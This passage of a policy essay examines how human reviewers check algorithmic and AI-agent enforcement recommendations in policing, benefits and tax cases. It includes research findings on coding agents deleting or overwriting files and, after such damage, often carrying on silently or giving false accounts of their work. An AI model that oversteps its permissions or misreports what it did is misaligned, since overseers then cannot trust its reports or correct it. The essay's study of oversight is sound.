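The remaining disagreement is about what an agency should do before it has good evidence. Green would make it wait. A supporter of the tool might prefer to start using it with human reviewers and learn from the results. Green's position seems stronger for arrests, because innocent people would be jailed while the agency learned. It is weaker when the existing human process is also unreliable, because that process would keep harming people while the agency waited.

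Green also argues that effective review could make an unjust tool harder to oppose. Testing might sometimes make such a tool easier to oppose, because a published catch rate of 20% would embarrass the agency. But Green's argument still applies to tools that people would object to even if they worked perfectly. For example, a careful reviewer could help police identify everyone at a protest more accurately, which is what the tool's opponents fear.

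### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators had no direct reading of an important water level, misjudged what was happening and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the equipment where the accident began.

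Detroit's police chief responded similarly to a wrongful arrest. "It wasn't facial recognition that failed", he told a television programme in 2021, blaming a "horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green points out that the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the technology.

However, some officers have a great deal of control. According to Robert Dillon's lawsuit, the detective who sought his arrest knew of three facts that pointed away from him and left them out of the warrant application. If that is true, blaming the software would understate the detective's responsibility. American courts can protect individual officers from damages, as they did in the Woodruff and Killinger cases, so the person arrested may struggle to hold anyone responsible.

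A fairer approach would blame each party only for what it controlled. The officer who had four minutes should be held responsible for overlooking a scar that is clearly visible in one photograph and absent from the other, and the police force for the missing alibi information and the lack of time.

### What the reviewer is there for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers for adding a human reviewer without deciding what that person should accomplish. They identify nine possible purposes, including correcting errors, taking over when a system fails, giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. They don't argue for or against having a human reviewer.

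Whether review has succeeded depends on its purpose. Spending four minutes reviewing each of 25,000 searches a month would take almost 1,700 hours of staff time, which slows the process down and gives police some reason to search less. But a four-minute review does almost nothing to protect a suspect who has an alibi.

If human review is meant to catch errors, Crootof and colleagues suggest that police buy only systems that meet a minimum standard of accuracy and that developers have designed and tested for human intervention. Lawmakers might also require training, decide how much job security reviewers need, and arrange audits before and during use. These measures would not address fears about the surveillance of Black communities, because those fears don't depend on whether a particular match is right.

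They also warn about double binds, in which a reviewer can't satisfy one demand without failing another. American doctors, for example, must consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score doesn't replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. An officer who must clear a queue of matches and also investigate each one properly faces a milder double bind.

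One objection is that a narrowly stated purpose could become a loophole. If a law required reviewers only to compare faces, they could ignore an alibi and still comply. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a minimum purpose, such as preventing action against the wrong person, and allowing review to serve other purposes. Without any stated purpose, however, an inspector who finds a catch rate of 60% can't tell whether the agency has passed.

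### Whether a human decision is better

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks why people should have this right. Huq argues that accuracy often doesn't justify it, because machines will often make fewer mistakes than humans at tasks both can do. These tasks are mainly high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare decisions, and exclude many questions that now go to trial. Huq would usually replace the right to a human decision with an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

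The best-known evidence on bail comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm on records from New York City and compared it with judges. The difficulty was that nobody knew how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they made use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others:

1. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100.
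2. The algorithm considers the 80 whom the lenient judge released, whose later behaviour is known, and picks the ten riskiest to jail.
3. The researchers compare the remaining 70 with the 70 whom the strict judge released.

Using this and other methods, they estimated that the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to about 25% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to about 42% without increasing missed court dates.

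This was a simulation, whereas the Dane County trial involved real decisions and found that a simpler algorithm would have done worse than the judge. The results don't necessarily conflict, since the tools and courts were different. Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges deciding alone, which doesn't establish how well a judge would review the algorithm's recommendations. A judge may also have a good reason unrelated to risk for releasing someone, such as a child who depends on that person. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue more broadly in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the flaws of human judgement don't justify handing decisions to machines, because judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations.

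### Dignity and the right to be heard

People may want a human decision even if it isn't more accurate, because being judged only by a machine seems degrading. Huq replies that appealing to "dignity" settles little until someone explains what dignity requires. He infers from the American right to a lawyer that the law values a free choice of representative more than personal participation. He adds that a criminal court can confuse a defendant as much as an algorithm can.

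A more specific requirement could be that the state, before detaining someone or taking their money, must let them answer the accusation in front of a person who can change the result. People with lawyers would still need this chance, because a lawyer also needs someone to persuade. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a similar right, modelled on due process. It could exist alongside Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine.

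A hearing can also bring out facts that no dataset contains. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Alain Vizcay Osorio could show that he hadn't been at the bank. These cases support a right to be heard more than a review of the file alone, because an official who never contacts the suspect may never learn the missing fact.

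Adam-Prassl (2026) is more pessimistic about the European version of the right, concluding in *The Right to a Human Decision* that it has delivered neither accuracy nor dignity. Adam-Prassl would keep human involvement but argues that the law needs other ways to give people agency. A chance to contest the decision could be one of them, though many people may lack the means to use it, as with any review on request.

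### Corroboration, advance testing and bans

Lawmakers could add other protections to human review or use them instead. To compare their effects, take the earlier example of 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong. Reviewers who look only at the photographs stop 60% of the wrong matches and 5% of the right ones. Suppose police can find independent evidence against 80% of the culprits and, through coincidence or error, against 10% of the innocent people.

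| Approach | Innocent people arrested | Culprits arrested | Culprits not arrested on these leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo review | 40 | 855 | 45 |
| Photo review, with the catch rate raised to 80% after testing | 20 | 855 | 45 |
| Corroboration without photo review | 10 | 720 | 180 |
| Photo review, then corroboration | 4 | 684 | 216 |
| Ban on face searches | 0 | 0 | 900 |

These numbers are invented, and police would catch some of the people in the last column in other ways.

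A corroboration rule, like those in several American states, addresses cases where a reviewer and a machine make the same mistake. It takes the most investigative time. At three hours per match, checking the 895 that pass photo review would take 2,685 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one officer's work. It also leaves some culprits free when no other evidence exists. In the table, adding photo review to corroboration spares six more innocent people but misses 36 more culprits. Police could reduce that number by reopening rejected matches if new evidence turns up.

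Corroborating an alleged debt may only require a payroll record, which is relatively easy to get. A rule requiring corroboration is harder to apply to a risk score, because no fingerprint or alibi can show whether someone will commit a crime next year.

Advance testing addresses faulty tools and reviewers who can't spot the tools' errors. It could have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's averaging rule before the department sent any letters, if testers had compared the results with real payslips. The main drawbacks are the need for specialist staff and a delay in starting, during which police lose whatever useful leads the tool would have produced. An agency also has to repeat the tests when the software or the reviewers' working conditions change. Testing can't protect a person whose match is one of the remaining errors, so it works better alongside corroboration than in place of it.

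A ban on face searches addresses harms that would remain even if the tool were accurate, such as the tracking of protesters. It removes the work of reviewing matches but adds ordinary detective work, and police lose correct leads along with false ones. Human judgment can also be worse than the algorithm it replaces. Under public pressure, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective algorithm for locating defective water pipes, and Huq reports that people deciding without it found them at a far lower rate. Detectives without face searches may rely more on eyewitnesses, who also pick innocent people.

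The case for a ban is strongest when no other protection would work. The EU, for example, has banned predictions of crime based solely on a person's profile. Before the predicted crime happens, police have no offence to investigate, the person cannot offer an alibi, and a reviewer cannot check whether the prediction is right.

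## Review when an AI agent recommends the enforcement action

Most reviewers described so far had one thing to check, such as a face match, a score or a fraud flag. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own searches and tools, and returns a result or takes an action. A benefits agency could give an agent a claimant's name and get back a written case for a penalty, with supporting records attached. Reviewing that case differs from checking a single output because the agent has already selected the records the reviewer will read.

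### What agencies use now

As of early December 2026, no public record appears to show a police, tax, benefits or immigration agency relying on an AI agent to recommend coercive action against named people. The closest case is a pilot at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. Other tools already do parts of what such an agent would do.

| Tool | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
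| Draft One | Drafts police reports from body camera audio | In use |
| ReportAI and BriefAI | Draft police reports and summarise cases | Dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating them |
| Longeye | Searches case files, phone calls and financial records | 35 agencies are in the early stages of adopting it |
| ELITE | Maps possible deportation targets and scores how reliable their addresses are | In use by US immigration officers |
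| IRS fraud tool | Summarises a taxpayer's reply and builds a case for an employee to decide | Pilot |
| ICE assistant | Gives staff access to large language models | Planned |
| Agentic policing | Searches all police data and names the likeliest suspect | Scenario |

Bracken reports in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) that an IRS official described the pilot in November as help with "rote" tasks after the agency has flagged a possible fraud. According to Kerry Thornhill's research note for Contestability, *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), older software flags unusual tax returns. The new tool then organises the correspondence, reads and summarises the pages the taxpayer sends back, and "build[s] a case", and an employee makes the decision. The tool could prepare a file for that decision without recommending what it should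 be. The official gave no date for wider use.

ELITE, which Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), is in use but may not be an agent. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) describes reports that it compiles dossiers on individuals from government databases, data brokers and the internet. The Department of Homeland Security says the tool produces "normalized address data" and is not a principal basis for significant decisions. That description keeps ELITE out of the "high-impact" category, so the federal minimum practices for testing and oversight don't apply.

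Sworn testimony makes the department's description hard to accept. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites a deportation officer who told a court that a raid was based on an ELITE lead, and that the officer did not know what data the system's recommendations were based on. An officer who does not know this cannot check the lead, whatever ELITE's technical category.

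An agency could also be using an agent without the public knowing. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE have not met even minimal federal standards of openness about their AI. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE. ICE's planned assistant has no clear timetable, according to *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026).

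The best-known account of agentic policing comes from Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University. In Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, Ferguson predicts that police will put all their data into an AI model and ask who the most likely suspect is. The notes to the Center for Humane Technology's September 2026 podcast *Flock is Just the Beginning* clarify that Ferguson was giving a theoretical account of a tool police may use in the future. People sometimes take such accounts as descriptions of current practice.

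Adoption surveys don't settle the matter either. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83% of the agencies at a police roundtable had deployed at least one AI tool, and cites a Google Cloud survey in which 55% of public sector leaders said their organisations used agentic AI. The roundtable was a small, invited group at an event that Microsoft hosted. Google Cloud sells AI agents, and its survey doesn't separate agents that answer routine emails from agents that investigate people.

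### AI-written police reports

Police reports provide the best existing evidence on how well officers check a written account that software has prepared. In the most automated version, a language model drafts the report from a body camera recording, and the officer edits and signs it.

Ferguson argues that police reports drafted by a language model from a recording can produce "generative suspicion", where the grounds for suspecting someone come partly from the model rather than from what the officer saw. The model writes by predicting likely text, so it may fill a gap in the recording with something that usually happens in such incidents. The report is often the only official record of an incident, and prosecutors and judges rely on it when they decide on charges, detention and plea bargains. Ferguson thinks the danger is greatest in minor cases, where police investigate little and the report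 may never face a serious challenge.

The argument depends on officers failing to remove the model's additions. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a test of this by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, who asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife.

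The same project found that AI tools make consequential mistakes. In an assault case, the input indicated that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility but gave no reason. The draft stated that the victim had refused to go. A defence lawyer could use that sentence to suggest that the injuries were minor, and an officer could easily miss the error because the sentence sounds so ordinary.

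The officers might do better at work, since they had no training in editing AI-written text and were taking part in a university exercise. An officer who attended the incident would also remember it. But an official reviewing an agent's case against a claimant has no such memory and depends much more on the file.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, no longer accept AI-written reports. They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. California and Utah instead require police to disclose that AI helped write a report. Those laws may not cover software that searches evidence without writing patrol reports. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*, an Oklahoma City detective says that the output of one such tool, Longeye, would probably count as internal work product, which police would not have to disclose.

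### What the summary leaves out

It is harder to notice what a summary leaves out than to correct a false statement in it. Thornhill gives a hypothetical example based on the IRS pilot. A taxpayer who has changed address answers an identity query with an explanation and three supporting documents, including a letter from her employer. The tool summarizes all this as "address documents provided". The summary is true, but the IRS employee who relies on it may never see the letter, and the taxpayer has no way to find out whether the employee saw it.

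A similar case could arise at a benefits agency, where an AI agent investigates a woman who claims benefits as a single parent. The agent finds 60 documents and recommends a fraud penalty because she seems to live with an undeclared partner. Its summary cites six of the documents, including records of a joint bank account and a car registered at her address. One of the other 54 is a tenancy agreement showing that the man moved out before she made her claim.

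A reviewer with 21 minutes who needs three minutes per document can check the six cited documents, all of which are genuine, and one other. If the reviewer picks the seventh at random, the chance that it is the tenancy agreement is 1 in 54, or about 2%. Even a reviewer who verified every citation would therefore almost always approve the penalty.

A reviewer given a risk score can form a view of the person from the file and compare it with the score. When an agent recommends enforcement, its theory of the case has already shaped the file. Ferguson objects that police and prosecutors would start with an answer and work backwards to see whether it was accurate. Detectives have always followed hunches, so this is a difference of degree, but a detective who builds a case by hand knows which leads went nowhere.

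### Four hundred cases a day

A reviewer who works 420 minutes a day can spend 21 minutes on each of 20 cases. If an agent delivers 400 cases, the reviewer has 63 seconds for each. The table assumes that 5% of the agent's recommendations are wrong. It also uses two invented figures for the share of those errors the reviewer catches, 60% at the slower pace and 20% at the faster one.

| Cases a day | Time per case | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones stopped | Wrong penalties |
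|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 minutes | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 63 seconds | 20 | 4 | 16 |

At the faster pace, the agent would have to be wrong in only one case in 800, compared with one in 20, to bring wrong penalties back to 0.4 a day. An agent might be that accurate, but the agency could find out only by having someone investigate a sample of cases slowly.

Keeping 21 minutes per case would take 20 reviewers, but the agency would probably need fewer because an agent can do some of the work that used to fill those minutes. If finding and sorting documents took 15 of the 21 minutes, a reviewer could spend the remaining six on each case and handle 70 cases a day. Six reviewers could handle 400 cases. The agency would still save a lot of labour, but far less than if it left all 400 cases to one person.

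Agencies are most tempted to accept an agent's recommendation without checking it when they are short of staff. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce last year, and its headcount has barely changed despite more than 4,000 hires in 2026, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). The National Policing Institute expects police supervisors to face more AI-assisted work than they can properly review. A participant at its roundtable had already seen colleagues accept outputs without scrutiny because the agency had never built the habit of checking them.

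### What people do when they supervise coding agents

Programmers have supervised AI agents on a large scale for longer than officials have. Coding agents often ask permission before they change a file or run a command, and a long session can produce hundreds of these requests. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as the requests accumulate.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to this. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the request for approval gave the user too little information to make a sensible choice. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the code will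 do.

These reports cover only failures and suspected weaknesses, so they can't establish how often approval fails. They do distinguish reviewer fatigue from a lack of information, two problems that an enforcement agency could confuse. Sending fewer requests would help a tired reviewer, but a reviewer who sees only "recommend penalty: undeclared partner" would still have too little information to judge the case.

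Figures Anthropic published in February 2026 on Claude Code, its coding agent, show that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of attention, but an interruption rate, like an override rate, doesn't show which mistakes people missed.

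Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also weakens the skills it requires, because people who stop doing a task get less practice at judging it. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of its evidence on skill loss comes from other kinds of AI use. But fraud investigators who only read finished files could plausibly lose the same kind of skill.

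The evidence from software applies only partly to officials. A programmer may find out within minutes that the code doesn't run, and can often restore the old version. An official who wrongly approves a penalty may never find out, especially if the claimant doesn't appeal. Many programmers stop checking even though they suffer from their own carelessness. But an official has a legal duty to the person affected, and might make one considered decision per case, which is less tiring than answering hundreds of small requests.

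Of the habits people use to oversee AI agents, interrupting is the least suited to reviewing enforcement recommendations. It works when someone can watch the agent and stop it before it does damage. An official who receives a finished case has nothing to interrupt, and after a penalty notice has gone out or officers have made an arrest, it is too late to prevent the harm.

### The fraud penalty under existing law

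Suppose the official in the single parent's case approves the penalty after a minute, as officials in that agency nearly always do.

In the EU, the woman could argue that the agent's recommendation is itself a solely automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, because the agency "draws strongly" on it. In SCHUFA, one company scored people and another made the decision, whereas this agency does both. She could more simply argue that the official's involvement was a formality. If either argument succeeded, the agency would need a law that authorised automated penalties and contained suitable safeguards. Germany bars full automation of decisions that need judgement, which would probably rule out such a penalty, because deciding whether two people live as a couple takes more than a fixed formula.

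When an agent chooses its own searches, the agency also can't be sure in advance which rules on sensitive data it must meet, unless it limits what the agent can open. If the agent opens a doctor's letter in the woman's file and relies on it, the stricter conditions for health data apply to her case, though they may not apply to the next one.

The AI Act would treat the agent as high-risk, since it helps decide whether to reclaim or reduce benefits. The exemption for preparatory tools wouldn't apply, because the agent evaluates a particular person and recommends a result. But the human oversight duties don't start until December 2027, and they set no minimum review time per case. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a benefits agency might record when the agent ran but not which documents the agent opened and ignored.

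American law would not require probable cause for the penalty, because the penalty is civil. A federal statute on computer matching may offer more protection. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues explain that an agency using a person's data in a matching programme must notify the person and let them verify the information before taking adverse action. The agency must normally verify the information independently too, which makes the statute an unusual example of a corroboration rule for benefits. The statute covers only certain comparisons of records, mostly for federal benefits and payroll, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues couldn't establish whether it covers ELITE.

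If prosecutors charged the woman and sought her arrest, they would need probable cause. After the Osorio ruling, telling the judge only that an agent had concluded she was a fraudster should not be enough. The prosecutors could reply that the agent had found real evidence, such as the joint account. That would be a good reply only if an investigator had read the bank records and described them to the judge, rather than just repeating the agent's summary in the affidavit.

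The missing tenancy agreement is harder to deal with. A defendant can challenge a warrant if the officer left out facts deliberately or recklessly. An investigator who never saw the agreement didn't leave it out deliberately or recklessly, so this rule might not cover the agent's omission. Ohio's rule on undisclosed inferences might work better here.

Agency policies could fill some of these gaps, but an agency can also waive its own policies. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes critics who point out that a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. Waivers under the directive must still be consistent with the law, which is a reason to put the important protections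 in a statute.

### What the reviewer would need

The general tests of meaningful review, such as authority, training and time, still apply when an agent recommends the penalty. They aren't sufficient, because a reviewer could meet all of them and still approve the penalty based on the six cited documents.

The reviewer first needs a full log of the agent's searches, including which documents it opened but didn't cite and which databases it never searched. The agency's own systems should produce this log, because an agent's description of its work can be wrong. In the file-damage cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent responded, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agreement among AI researchers, includes auditability and legibility in its ten principles for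 managing agents, but warns that some of the practices behind such principles are more mature than others.

A complete log could be too long to read, so the agency should also require a search for evidence against the conclusion and put the results at the top of the file. In the single parent's case, the search would look for evidence that the man lived elsewhere. A tenancy agreement is an obvious thing to look for, and the reviewer could open it in the first three minutes instead of having a 2% chance of finding it. A separate agent or a person should do this second search, because the original agent may repeat its own mistake.

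The reviewer should also read some original records before reading the agent's argument, starting with anything the accused person has sent in. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI system when they see its answer before forming their own. Reading the woman's letter first would take a few minutes and give the reviewer a specific claim to check: that the man had moved out.

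Reviewers can't do any of this in 63 seconds, so the agency needs to cap the number of cases each one handles. It should set the cap by timing careful reviews, and hold back any recommendations that exceed it. A target for average review time would be easier to evade, because reviewers could spend an hour on one difficult case and approve the next 50 at a glance.

Someone must also review the agent's instructions. "Find evidence of an undeclared partner" and "establish whether this claimant lives alone" could lead an agent to different documents in the same file. A biased instruction would affect all 400 cases a day, much as Robodebt's averaging rule did, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time would struggle to notice it. The agency could test new instructions on closed cases whose true outcome it knows, and repeat the test whenever it changes the instructions or the underlying model.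 *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a report which found that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of uses for AI.

Tests that use planted errors would also have to change. Axon, which makes Draft One, already sells a product that inserts errors into draft reports to see whether officers remove them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that these errors may not resemble the ones AI makes. For an agent's case file, the most useful test would be to leave a document that clears the person out of the summary but keep it in the records, then count how many reviewers find it.

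The approval step could also be modeled on software. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user has seen their effects and accepted them. On 112 routine tasks, it succeeded as often as the usual approach with fewer user interactions. A benefits system could similarly hold every penalty as a draft and show the official how much money the woman would lose and when. That would make clear what the official was approving, though not whether she was guilty.

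### Agents that look for innocence

An agent could also make review much better. Several of the mistakes described earlier happened because nobody looked for evidence that was fairly easy to get. Bank records placed Angela Lipps in Tennessee, and payroll records would have disproved many Robodebt claims. An agent could request and compare such records for every case, without the lapses in attention that repetitive work causes in people.

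Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Longeye's users report saving a lot of time. The Oklahoma City detective went from spending about 20 hours a week on murder suspects' jail calls to less than five. Longeye also links each finding to its source, which makes false claims easier to detect. Marc Caudel, a defence investigator who has worked with innocence organisations, has begun testing it and thinks such tools could narrow the resource gap between defence and prosecution. The company offers public defenders a discount.

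However, most of the successes that police describe involve building cases. In one, a detective used Longeye to translate a suspect's phone calls and found a confession. Most cases that involved the tool have not yet reached a verdict, and saving time on listening to calls doesn't show that detectives used that time to look for innocent explanations. Links to sources also don't show what the tool left out.

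Zhong and colleagues offer more direct evidence that agents can catch errors, though in software. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects and showed them what each command had actually changed. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, so the agents left them for the user to reject. An agent checking a fraud case might likewise catch an error when a document plainly contradicts the accusation, but miss one when the evidence fits its instructions.

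An agency could test whether adding an agent that argues for the claimant improves review, using closed cases that include some known false accusations. One group of officials would receive the first agent's argument for a penalty, a second would also receive another agent's argument for the claimant, and a third would work from the original records alone. The agency would compare how many false accusations each group stopped, how many correct ones it rejected, and how long it took. If the second group did best, every review should include an agent that argues for the claimant. Adding one would cost little because the agency already has the records and the software.
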